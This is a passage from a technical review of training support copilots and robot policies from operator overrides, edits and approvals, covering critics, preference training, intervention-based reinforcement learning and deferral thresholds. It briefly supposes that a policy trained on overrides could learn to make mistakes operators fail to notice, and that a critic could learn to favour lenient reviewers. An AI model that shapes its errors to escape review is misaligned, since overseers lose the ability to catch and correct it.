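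| Logged examples | Corrected examples | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on overridden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.10% | 17.60% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67.25% | 22.92% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to the full set of logs raised accuracy on the overridden cases by almost 11 percentage points, or about 270 more matches in 2,500. Accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed. Accuracy on the overridden cases started low, at 14.88%, partly because that test contains only cases that the policy in use had got wrong or that operators had chosen to handle differently.

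The ordinary logs still matter. With 40,000 corrections, using only 40,000 logged examples instead of the full logs lowered accuracy by about 12 points on ordinary cases and almost 6 points on overridden ones. At Pinterest, training on a model's errors alone led to a collapse, as described under "Finding errors in cases nobody reviews".

It is hard to explain why, with 100,000 logged examples, the policy trained with 10,000 corrections did more than 10 points worse on ordinary cases than the one trained with 20,000. A shortage of data is probably not the reason, since policies trained on 32,000 and 64,000 logged examples in a separate T-Tech experiment differed by less than two points. T-Tech gives only one result per mix, so the training run may have gone badly. It would also be unwise to read much into small differences between the other mixes.

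All these figures probably understate how often the policy chooses an acceptable action. T-Tech counts most actions as correct only if they match the operator's exactly, although it allows small differences in the wording of messages. In the phone number request, one operator might check that the old number is free before asking about the SIM, and another might ask first. Both orders could be fine, but only the order in the log counts as correct. Borovkov and colleagues call this the multiple paths problem. It is likely to be worse on the overridden cases, because many of the overridden proposals were acceptable and a policy that repeats one gets no credit.

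For the same reason, the 11-point gain doesn't mean the policy's error rate fell by 11 points. If an operator softened a message that was already correct, a policy that learns the softer wording scores higher without having fixed an error. T-Tech partly addresses this by tracking the acceptance rate in copilot mode, where an operator judges the proposal itself rather than comparing it with a single recorded action.

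### Retraining robots between and during shifts

Sirius needs a person to watch each robot all the time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant watching with a failure detector, which compares the robot's progress with recorded demonstrations and calls an operator when the two differ too much, so one person can look after several robots. The robot rewinds to an earlier position while the operator resets the scene, so the correction starts from a state in which the task is still possible. A mug that has fallen on its side, for example, may be hard even for a human operator to hang up.

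The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task began with 50 human demonstrations. They then ran the robot in three stages and retrained the policy after the first and second. Each stage had 30 trials to set the detector's threshold and 30 more for evaluation and data collection.

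Over the three stages, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. But ARMADA's rate started higher because of the rewinding, so it had more room to fall. Success rates are better evidence of improvement, and they rose by 25.9% on average with ARMADA, more than four times the gain with Sirius. When Yu and colleagues switched off the rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less.

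Even after retraining on corrections, the robot still misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to perception, which more examples of good movements may not improve.

ARMADA retrains between stages, but Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, describe a system called TIDE that retrains while the robot is working. A person takes over when necessary, a separate computer trains on the new data, and the robot receives an updated policy after every five successful attempts. The team tested TIDE on four tasks for a two-armed robot: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour.

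TIDE labels each short stretch of movement according to whether the person or the policy produced it, and trains on both kinds. In the bit-insertion session, the person controlled 3.69% of the 38,839 recorded steps. The final policy completed 80.0% of that task's milestones on average, compared with 65.0% without the labels and 67.5% with only the human stretches from the session. These results support Sirius's decision to keep uncorrected steps, though they come from one task with 20 trials per version. TIDE also trains only on attempts that end in success, which makes uncorrected steps safer to imitate. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the data.

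The comparison method used a fixed policy to collect data for the same length of time, then trained on the data afterwards. In 20 trials per task without human help, the two methods completed bit insertion equally often, and TIDE completed one more trial on each towel task and two more on chain packing. Retraining during the session gave the robot better policies sooner, but there is little sign that the final policy was better.

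### Whether fewer interventions mean a better policy

In both Sirius and TIDE, people intervened less as training went on. This trend doesn't prove that the policy improved, because several other changes can also produce it.

Supervisors may relax and catch fewer errors, which lowers the rate, as in the formula for overrides. They may also become more tolerant of unusual but harmless behaviour. Liu and colleagues had only one operator per task and note that this person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk could have affected the results. The findings of Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that, if people step in when progress stalls, a policy that moves quickly towards the wrong result may attract fewer interventions than one that pauses and then reaches the right one.

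Supervisors may also get faster with practice. Robot studies often report the intervention rate, the share of steps under human control, which depends on how long each takeover lasts. If a robot needs rescuing ten times in 10,000 steps and each rescue takes 100 steps, the rate is 10%. If each rescue later takes only 60 steps, the rate falls to 6%, although the robot fails as often as before.

The work itself can become easier, for instance when a support centre gets many difficult requests after a product launch and then fewer over time. Where a detector triggers requests for help, as in ARMADA, the rate of requests depends on the detector's threshold as well as on the policy.

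A direct test is to run the policy without help and count how often it succeeds. The combined success rate of person and robot doesn't measure what the policy can do alone. In the Sirius experiments it was 100%, because the operator rescued every failing attempt. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) therefore reports the robot's success without human help separately from that of the supervised system. Gu and colleagues also rely on trials without takeovers, all from the same set of starting positions. They state that their falling intervention rate doesn't measure autonomous performance or separate learning from other changes over time.

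A bank can't let an untested policy make mistakes with real customers just to count them, but it could keep an old version of the policy in copilot mode and give it a random share of the cases, without telling operators which version made each proposal. Suppose both versions start with an override rate of 20%, and a month later the rate is 12% for the retrained version and 15% for the old one. The old version hasn't changed, so its five-point drop must come from the operators or the cases. Retraining can therefore account for only three points of the retrained version's eight-point drop. Even those three may partly reflect wording that operators like better, so the bank would still need an independent check of the proposals.

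## Learning from accept and reject decisions

Imitation learning uses the action the operator took but ignores the operator's rejection of the copilot's proposal. A developer can use rejections and acceptances to train a critic that scores new proposals, or to train the policy to prefer corrections to the proposals they replaced. These decisions can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

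### Training a critic on operators' verdicts

T-Tech starts its critic from the same model as its policy and fine-tunes it on the copilot record. The critic reads the session so far and then the proposed action, and outputs a single word, "accept" or "reject". T-Tech uses the probability of "accept" as the score. Borovkov and colleagues found this more stable than adding a new output layer, because it reuses what the model already learned.

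A simpler option is to use the policy's own confidence as the score. But confidence measures how much more probable the policy makes one action than the others, not how likely an operator is to approve it. If three different next steps would all be fine, the policy might give each a probability of only about a third, while a critic can score all three at 0.9.

T-Tech compared the two signals on past decisions:

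| Signal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own confidence | 70.84% | 73.43% | 70.96% |
| Trained critic | 74.68% | 73.53% | 73.99% |

Normally, precision is the share of approved proposals that operators had accepted, recall is the share of accepted proposals that the model approves, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For the policy's confidence, that mean would be 72.11%, which doesn't match the published F1, so T-Tech may have calculated each metric separately for acceptances and rejections and then averaged the results. In that case, 74.68% isn't an estimate of the share of automated actions that operators would accept.

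The critic's advantage is modest, and Borovkov and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The test also treats the critic as a plain yes-or-no classifier, whereas in live use T-Tech sets a threshold to reach a higher rate of agreement with operators.

### Approval and correctness

A critic trained this way predicts whether an operator would approve a message, but operators reject some acceptable messages and approve some wrong ones. Even a critic that predicted their decisions perfectly might give a low score to a correct but curt message and a high score to a polite message that misstates a refund rule. The second error is worse because a customer gets the wrong information, while the first only takes up a little of an operator's time.

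A critic trained on accept and reject decisions may learn partly about the reviewer. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 interactions at a large technology company to predict which suggestions from a coding assistant a developer would accept. Their model was right 97.3% of the time on the original data and 92.2% of the time on a balanced set. The two most important inputs were the version of the developer's editor and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. The editor version partly reflects the quality of the suggestions, because newer editors tended to come with newer models, but the past acceptance rate describes the developer rather than the new code.

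That is fine for hiding suggestions a developer would dismiss anyway, but it would be a poor basis for automation, because a proposal would score higher just for reaching a lenient reviewer. T-Tech doesn't list the operator's identity among its critic's inputs, but if lenient operators handled most requests of one type, the critic could still learn to score that type too high.

An assistant can have a higher acceptance rate without being more useful. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) describes filters that JetBrains trained on accept and reject logs to decide which code completions to show. In live tests in three programming languages, the acceptance rate rose by between 33% and 48%. The share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%, but this fall wasn't statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group. The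 filters may have hidden some useful completions along with the bad ones.

JetBrains also has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones, since users can't accept or reject completions they never see. This makes the product noticeably worse for users, so the company had much less data for training the filters than it wanted.

Approval is least reliable when the person giving it can't see the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small language models that worked by day and retrained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that saw only the user's request and reaction. In a customer service simulation, the customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. This judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which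 the customer had thanked the agent.

Although the user in a shopping simulation knew what the model had bought, one version of the judge wrongly classified polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed nearly as well as models trained on true outcomes, but they later declined because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the more failures among the training examples, the worse the model performed at the end (a rank correlation of −0.81).

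Support operators see more than Kongsilp's customers did, but an operator who approves a message promising a refund may never find out whether the refund arrived. Before training a critic on acceptances, a company could therefore check them against later events, such as the customer returning with the same problem.

### Preferring the correction to the proposal

Unlike a critic, preference training changes the policy itself. It uses pairs of actions in which one is better than the other. An override supplies such a pair, with the correction, *a*⁺, as the better action and the rejected proposal, *a*⁻, as the worse one.

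*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, introduced a way to train on these pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(*a*⁺) / π₀(*a*⁺)) − log(π(*a*⁻) / π₀(*a*⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an action in that state, and π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the correction gains probability relative to the proposal.

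Suppose the policy initially gives the question about the SIM a probability of 0.6 and the operator's correction, opening a procedure, a probability of 0.2. If training moves these to 0.3 and 0.4, the term in square brackets is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If training moves them to 0.075 and 0.1, the term is log 8 − log 2, which is also about 1.39. The loss is the same, but in the second case the correction has become less likely, and 82.5% of the probability is now on actions that no operator suggested.

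*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a pair shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. Training towards the preferred answer can do harm if that answer is worse than what the model would already write. Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a variant of the method that accounts for this. The paper also recommends pairs that differ in as few ways as possible, so that it is clear what made one answer better.

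T-Tech tried both methods on a policy it had already trained by imitation. The policy's accuracy on production cases fell from 76.03% to 69.97% with DPO and to 68.73% with APO.

Borovkov and colleagues suggest three causes. The pairs came only from states where an operator had stepped in, so training on them shifted the policy towards difficult cases and away from ordinary work. Many of the rejected proposals were acceptable, so the policy often learned style or caution from the pairs. Some kinds of pair also recurred, such as an operator clicking a control where the policy had proposed a message. The policy could therefore reduce the loss by clicking more often, without learning when a click was right.

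T-Tech's counts make the last cause plausible. In 6,206 (66%) of the 9,370 overrides it sorted, the operator took a different kind of action from the one proposed. The operator edited or softened the proposed message in only 766. Those 766 pairs of original and edited messages have the small, clear differences that *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* recommends, but they are also among the overrides most likely to reflect the operator's taste.

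T-Tech didn't test the causes separately. It published results only for ordinary production cases, so preference training may still have helped on cases like the overridden ones, where imitating corrections produced its gains. The comparison with imitation also isn't quite fair, because T-Tech's best imitation run mixed corrections with ordinary examples, while the preference pairs came only from overrides.

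An override also stops the policy's plan, so nobody finds out whether the next few steps would have led to a good result. Borovkov and colleagues think judging whole sequences of steps would solve most of these problems. But the policy would need a safe copy of the bank's platform to practise in and a way to score the finished cases.

### Learning from edits

Preference training has worked better when people edit a text than when they replace one action with another. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit provides three signals. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is something the model can learn to reduce.

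They analysed mathematically when each signal works best. Let γ be the lowest probability that a user's edit turns a draft into the ideal reply. The edited replies, taken as a whole, are at most (1 − γ) times as far from ideal as the drafts. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the gap remains and imitation works well. If γ is 0.2, up to four fifths of the gap may remain, and collecting more edits won't close it, because the model learns to write partly corrected replies.

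Preference training avoids this limit because it learns from the direction of the edit. But it needs data that covers the kinds of reply the new policy might write, and users whose edits are more likely to improve a reply than worsen it. Learning from the size of the edit is most efficient when a simple rule predicts how much editing a reply will need.

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on summaries and emails. The user was another language model with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a respectful tone. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet all of its preferences, and a "weak" user edited to meet only some of them. After training, a strong user edited 200 new drafts. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

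| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when the training edits were incomplete. DPO did better than imitation on emails, but with a strong user's edits it made summaries worse than no training. DPO also tended to produce repetitive text, which the researchers had to trim. Combining the two methods gave by far the best summaries, though it hardly helped with emails when the edits were incomplete.

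These results show that preference training can work on feedback from ordinary use. They don't contradict T-Tech's results, because the simulated users edited only to satisfy a real preference, while many of T-Tech's operators overrode proposals that were already acceptable.

Airbnb dealt with that problem by checking the edits before retraining on them. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes short notes while an operator works on a case. The operator can correct a note, and the model uses the corrected version when it writes the next one. A language model later checks each edited note for correctness and completeness, and people review a sample. If an edited note fails, a stronger model rewrites it. Airbnb then keeps only the pairs of original and new notes in which the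 new one is clearly better.

With 8,000 examples and one round of preference training, the overall quality score on 1,200 cases rose from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain. Almost all the gain came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. A language model both helped choose the pairs and graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Wu and colleagues didn't train on unfiltered edits for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the filter contributed.

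### Penalising the action before a takeover

T-Tech uses critics and preference pairs to judge one action at a time. Reinforcement learning can also assign part of the penalty to earlier steps. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an action a reward of −1 if the supervisor intervenes straight after it and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to maximise its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, an action that leads to a penalty two steps later is worth −0.81, so the policy learns to avoid that action as well. In a support chat, this could discourage the click that opened the wrong procedure, even though operators never judge that click directly.

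The supervisor has to notice when something is going wrong but doesn't have to know how to fix it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learned to avoid interventions would try to stay out of that situation.

The method did well in simulation even when the supervisor was bad at the task. On a walking task where a strong reference policy scores 100, a supervisor who scored about 20 trained a policy that scored 103. HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's recovery actions, reached 12. But the simulated supervisors' judgment of the robot was set separately from their skill at the task, and could be much better. When the interventions came at random times instead, the average score on a pen-turning task fell from 78 to 35.

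Luo and colleagues also tested the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. It learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate within 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

Support operators' overrides are a less reliable signal. RLIF would penalise the correct proposals that they override but not the wrong ones that they accept. Over time, the policy could learn to make the kinds of mistake that operators don't notice.

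### When the correction is no better than the proposal

People supervising robots often give worse corrections than demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that after an average action during a takeover, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have needed after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person stepped in.

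Most importantly for preference training, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If a developer treated every correction as better than the action it replaced, about 30% to 48% of the preference pairs would be wrong or tied.

The Q-OIL method treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot earns a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the policy to explore where the person led it, and the task reward shows whether going there helps complete the task.

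Reinforcement learning normally passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the bonus would also reward the mistakes that prompted the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. It uses the first, which leaves out the bonus, to value everything after the current step. The policy learns from the second, which adds the bonus for the current step only. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become rarer.

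Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. One likely reason for RLIF's failure is that the action just before a takeover often isn't what caused the trouble. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, failed in every attempt.

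### Recognising the moment before a correction

The timing of corrections can also teach a system when it needs help. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's policy fixed and trained a small add-on to adjust its movements at difficult moments. A person first corrected the robot in about eight to ten runs per task. They used these corrections to train a gate, a model that decides when to activate the add-on.

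One gate was trained on the states during corrections and another on the five states just before each correction began. Both were then tested on 10 runs in which the robot worked alone. The first gate didn't switch on in any of them, and the second switched on in all 10. A person correcting the robot has already moved it into a position it might not reach alone, so the first gate had learned to recognise situations that rarely arise without a person.

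When the task was to insert a marker into a groove, even the better gate detected only 17 of 36 corrections in runs excluded from its training. The gate may also depend on when a particular operator chooses to step in.

The add-on learned from success at the task, and the corrections only limited when it acted and in which directions it could move the arm. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 12 of 36 trials without the add-on and 27 of 36 with it. An add-on that imitated the corrections through the same gate succeeded in 11 of 36. That version could move the arm in any direction, so the difference can't be attributed to the learning signal alone.

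The same mistake is easy to make with support logs. Suppose an operator rejects the question about the SIM and opens another procedure, and the software stores the screen only then. A critic trained on these records could learn to treat the new procedure as a sign of a bad proposal. In live use, the critic has to judge the proposal before the operator opens another procedure. T-Tech avoids this problem by pairing each verdict with the state in which the policy made the proposal.

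### Choosing a use for the record

A critic is the best starting point for a support centre that wants to automate some cases. It can learn from acceptances as well as overrides, and it leaves the policy's proposals unchanged. Its labels are only as accurate as the operators' knowledge of the outcome, so the company should check a sample independently.

Preference training makes more sense for messages and notes, where the operator edits a text and someone can check that the edit improved it. Adding ordinary examples to imitate should make this training safer. When the operator does something entirely different, imitating the correction is better supported than preference training, at least by T-Tech's evidence.

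Reinforcement learning from interventions needs a system that can try a task many times without causing serious harm. RLIF also needs supervisors who step in at the right moments, while Q-OIL and the add-on need a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. These conditions can hold for a robot inserting pegs but not for a bank's live chat, because each failed attempt there affects a real customer.

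## Coverage, error rate and the choice to defer

To choose a threshold, a company can test each one on a sample of cases whose right answers it knows. This shows how much work the system would do alone and how many of its mistakes would reach customers unchecked.

### The coverage curve

Suppose the sample has *n* cases. For a threshold τ, coverage *C* and the selective error rate *R* are:

*C*(τ) = (number of cases scoring τ or more) / *n*

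*R*(τ) = (number of wrong cases scoring τ or more) / (number of cases scoring τ or more)

The product *C* × *R* is the share of all incoming cases that the system gets wrong without anyone checking.

In this invented example, a critic sorted 1,000 cases into four bands, from most to least confident. The last three columns show what happens if the company automates a given band and every band above it.

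| Cases in band | Right in band | Coverage | Unreviewed errors | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 96% | 70% | 16 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 85% | 90% | 46 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 100% | 86 | 8.6% |

Plotting the selective error rate against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. At full coverage, the selective error rate is the model's overall error rate, here 8.6%. How far it falls at lower coverage depends on how well the critic ranks the cases. A critic that scored at random would produce a flat line at 8.6%. A perfect critic would keep the error rate at zero until coverage reached 91.4%, the share of cases the model gets right.

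The curve depends only on the order of the scores. A critic that gave the four bands scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would produce the same curve as one whose scores matched the true accuracy. Hendrickx and colleagues note that, for this reason, an accurate ranking is often enough.

If the company limits the selective error rate to 3%, it can automate the first two bands, for a coverage of 70%. The second band on its own is wrong 4% of the time, but it qualifies because the limit applies to the average across both bands, and the first band is accurate enough to keep that average within the limit.

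Suppose retraining raises accuracy in the third band from 85% to 95%. The company can then automate that band too, bringing coverage to 90% with a selective error rate of 2.9%. The service still meets its limit, but unreviewed errors rise from 16 to 26 per 1,000 incoming cases. A limit on the error rate doesn't cap the number of customers who get a wrong answer. If the company had instead limited unreviewed errors to 20 per 1,000 incoming cases, it would have had to leave the third band with its operators or automate only part of it.

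### Why accuracy alone doesn't determine coverage

Before retraining, the model in this example is right 91.4% of the time. The actual critic lets the company automate 70% of cases within the 3% error limit. A perfect critic would raise that to about 94%, since out of every 1,000 cases the company could automate the 914 correct ones and 28 wrong ones. With a random critic, the company couldn't automate anything, because no threshold would meet the limit.

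Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this effect on 16 AI systems, each of which audited 750 clinical cases. In one type of case, the system had to search a patient's record and decide whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict of yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood without review, and the rest went to a human reviewer.

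The target was for at least 76% of final verdicts to be right, counting both automated and reviewed cases. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target for safety. They then tested it on the other half. (The statistics of approving a threshold come under "Evidence needed to automate more cases".)

Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review to meet the target, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When a right verdict and a wrong one were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

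No clinician reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time, whatever the case, and calculated the system's overall reliability as:

coverage × accuracy of automated verdicts + share reviewed × 0.9

They also repeated the analysis with other values for the reviewers' success rate, and the gap between the two systems changed a great deal:

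| Assumed success of review | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

A good ranking matters most when reviewers make mistakes. With perfect reviewers, the gap nearly disappears, because each review helps so much that a system can reach the target even if it is mediocre at picking which cases to send.

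Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair because the two systems had similar accuracy but differed in ranking quality, so the size of the gap isn't typical. Across all 16 systems, though, accuracy and ranking quality were almost uncorrelated (−0.12), which supports the general point.

A system with a better ranking can still need more review at some targets. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better ranking, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Systems tend to reuse a few confidence levels, and a threshold can't separate cases with equal scores. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 percentage points, so it sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and had to send every case to review.

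A target of 76% is also low for most real work. Calculated from the published figures, the error rate on unreviewed verdicts was about 16% for Sonnet 5 and about 22% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers also required the system to reach its verdict without a serious procedural fault, neither model could be deployed at this target.

### Errors per step and errors per session

T-Tech's target for agreement with operators (for example, 90%) applies to single actions, but its 45% automation figure counts whole sessions, which usually contain several actions.

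Errors compound across steps in the same way as the critic's approvals. If a session has five critical actions and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of sessions (0.9⁵) are free of error. For 95% of such sessions to be free of error, each action would have to be right 99% of the time.

Errors in real sessions probably cluster rather than occur independently, because an unusual request can cause errors at every step and one wrong click can spoil the next few actions. The share of sessions free of error could range from 50%, if no two mistakes fell in the same session, to 90%, if the mistakes were concentrated in as few sessions as possible. A company can't work out the session error rate from the step error rate alone, so it has to check whole sessions.

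T-Tech's 90% target doesn't imply that 41% of its automated sessions go wrong, because many sessions may have fewer than five critical actions and not every action that an operator would reject is an error. Borovkov and colleagues also had operators rate how cases were handled, without telling them which group each case came from, and found no significant difference from all-human service.

The definition of a session also affects coverage. T-Tech counts a session as automated if the system has replied and the customer doesn't answer within a time limit. If the customer writes again later, that starts a new session. A customer who gives up after an unhelpful answer therefore counts toward the automation rate, and one who comes back to complain may count toward it twice.

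### Chow's rule

One way to choose a limit such as 3% is to compare the cost of an error with the cost of a review. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credit the optimal rule to C. K. Chow, who had studied machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the system should decline to decide when its probability of error is above a level set by the relative costs of errors and refusals.

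The derivation is short. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is wrong, *L* the cost of an error and *K* the cost of a review. Acting alone has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Deferring costs *K*, if the reviewer always gets the case right. Deferring is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *K* / *L*

Suppose that a review costs €3 and an error costs €50. The cut-off is 3/50, or 6%, so the company should automate the bands with error rates of 1% and 4% and defer those with 15% and 40%. The total cost for the 1,000 cases confirms this:

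| Coverage | Cost of reviews | Cost of unreviewed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 |
| 40% | €1,800 | €200 | €2,000 |
| 70% | €900 | €800 | €1,700 |
| 90% | €300 | €2,300 | €2,600 |
| 100% | €0 | €4,300 | €4,300 |

After retraining, the third band's error rate falls to 5%, just under the cut-off. Automating it saves €600 in reviews and adds ten errors, which cost €500 in total. Automation saves money here as long as each error costs less than €60. Unlike a limit on the average error rate, Chow's rule applies to each band separately, so a low error rate in one band can't offset a high one in another.

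The cost of a mistake also differs between cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of text with reading an amount of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. If a mistaken payment costs €500, the cut-off falls to 0.6%, and the company shouldn't automate even the most confident band. The cost of review can vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule for when it does. T-Tech's design allows separate thresholds for actions of different importance, which is a simple way to account for these differences.

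To apply the rule, the critic only has to judge which side of the cut-off each case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is a probability of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

A copilot may fail to defer when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between ambiguous cases, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, and novel ones. Many common models estimate only how the input relates to the answer, so they can't detect that an input is new and may still assign high confidence to their answer. A company therefore needs a separate check for novelty. T-Tech uses automatic rules to find unknown buttons and fields in its logs, and counts how many sessions fail them each day.

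### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule as used above treats a deferred case as solved. But reviewers miss errors and sometimes turn a correct proposal into a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time, and reviewers fix 60% of its errors but spoil 1% of its correct proposals. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 920 right and 80 wrong. Reviewers fix 48 of the 80 and spoil about 9 of the 920, so about 959 cases, or 95.9%, are right after review. Review therefore reduces the number of errors from 80 to about 41.

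This can change the decision. Reviewing all 1,000 cases at €3 each costs €3,000. If reviewers were perfect, review would prevent €4,000 worth of errors and pay for itself. With these reviewers it prevents only about €1,940 worth, so the company would do better to automate.

*Learning to defer* refers to methods that take the reviewer's performance into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and showed that the older approach is a special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input. Their example is a skin cancer detector that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and has low confidence on them. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

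With *q* as the probability that the answer is still wrong after review, the rule becomes:

defer when *p* − *q* > *K* / *L*

Review has to lower the probability of error by enough to justify its cost. Applying the same reviewers to the four bands from before retraining shows where that happens:

| Right before review | Cases | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 5.6 |
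| 96% | 300 | 12 | 7.7 |
| 85% | 200 | 30 | 13.7 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 16.6 |

In the top band, review makes the results slightly worse because the reviewers introduce more errors than they fix. At these rates, this happens whenever the model is right more than about 98.4% of the time. Reviewing the top two bands would take 700 reviews and remove fewer than three errors. In the bottom band, 100 reviews remove about 23 errors.

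Although unreviewed errors rise from 16 to 26, the total number of wrong answers that reach customers falls slightly. Before retraining, with 70% coverage, about 30 errors survive review in the other two bands, for a total of 46. After retraining, with 90% coverage, the total is about 43. If the company retrained the model but kept coverage at 70%, the total would be about 39, so the additional automation adds about four errors and saves 200 reviews.

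The table assumes that reviewers are equally good in every band, which is optimistic if errors in difficult cases are also harder to fix. Even under that assumption, the quality of reviewed cases depends on the threshold. After review, 90% of deferred cases are right at 70% coverage, but 83% are right at 90% coverage, where only the hardest 100 cases are deferred. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed figure of 90% leaves out this effect.

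### Training a model to defer

A company could train one model to estimate *p* and another to estimate *q*, then compare the estimates. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that it can be better to train the model and the deferral rule together.

In one example, a task has two groups of cases, and the human expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and does badly on both. If the training takes account of the expert, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Training this way matters most when the model is too small, or has too little data, to learn the whole task.

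Their method adds one more possible output, "defer", to the usual list of answers. For each training example, the model learns to raise the probability of the right answer. If the expert also got that example right, the model learns to raise the probability of "defer" as well. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs settle at:

- for each answer, (probability that the answer is right) / (1 + *h*)
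- for "defer", *h* / (1 + *h*)

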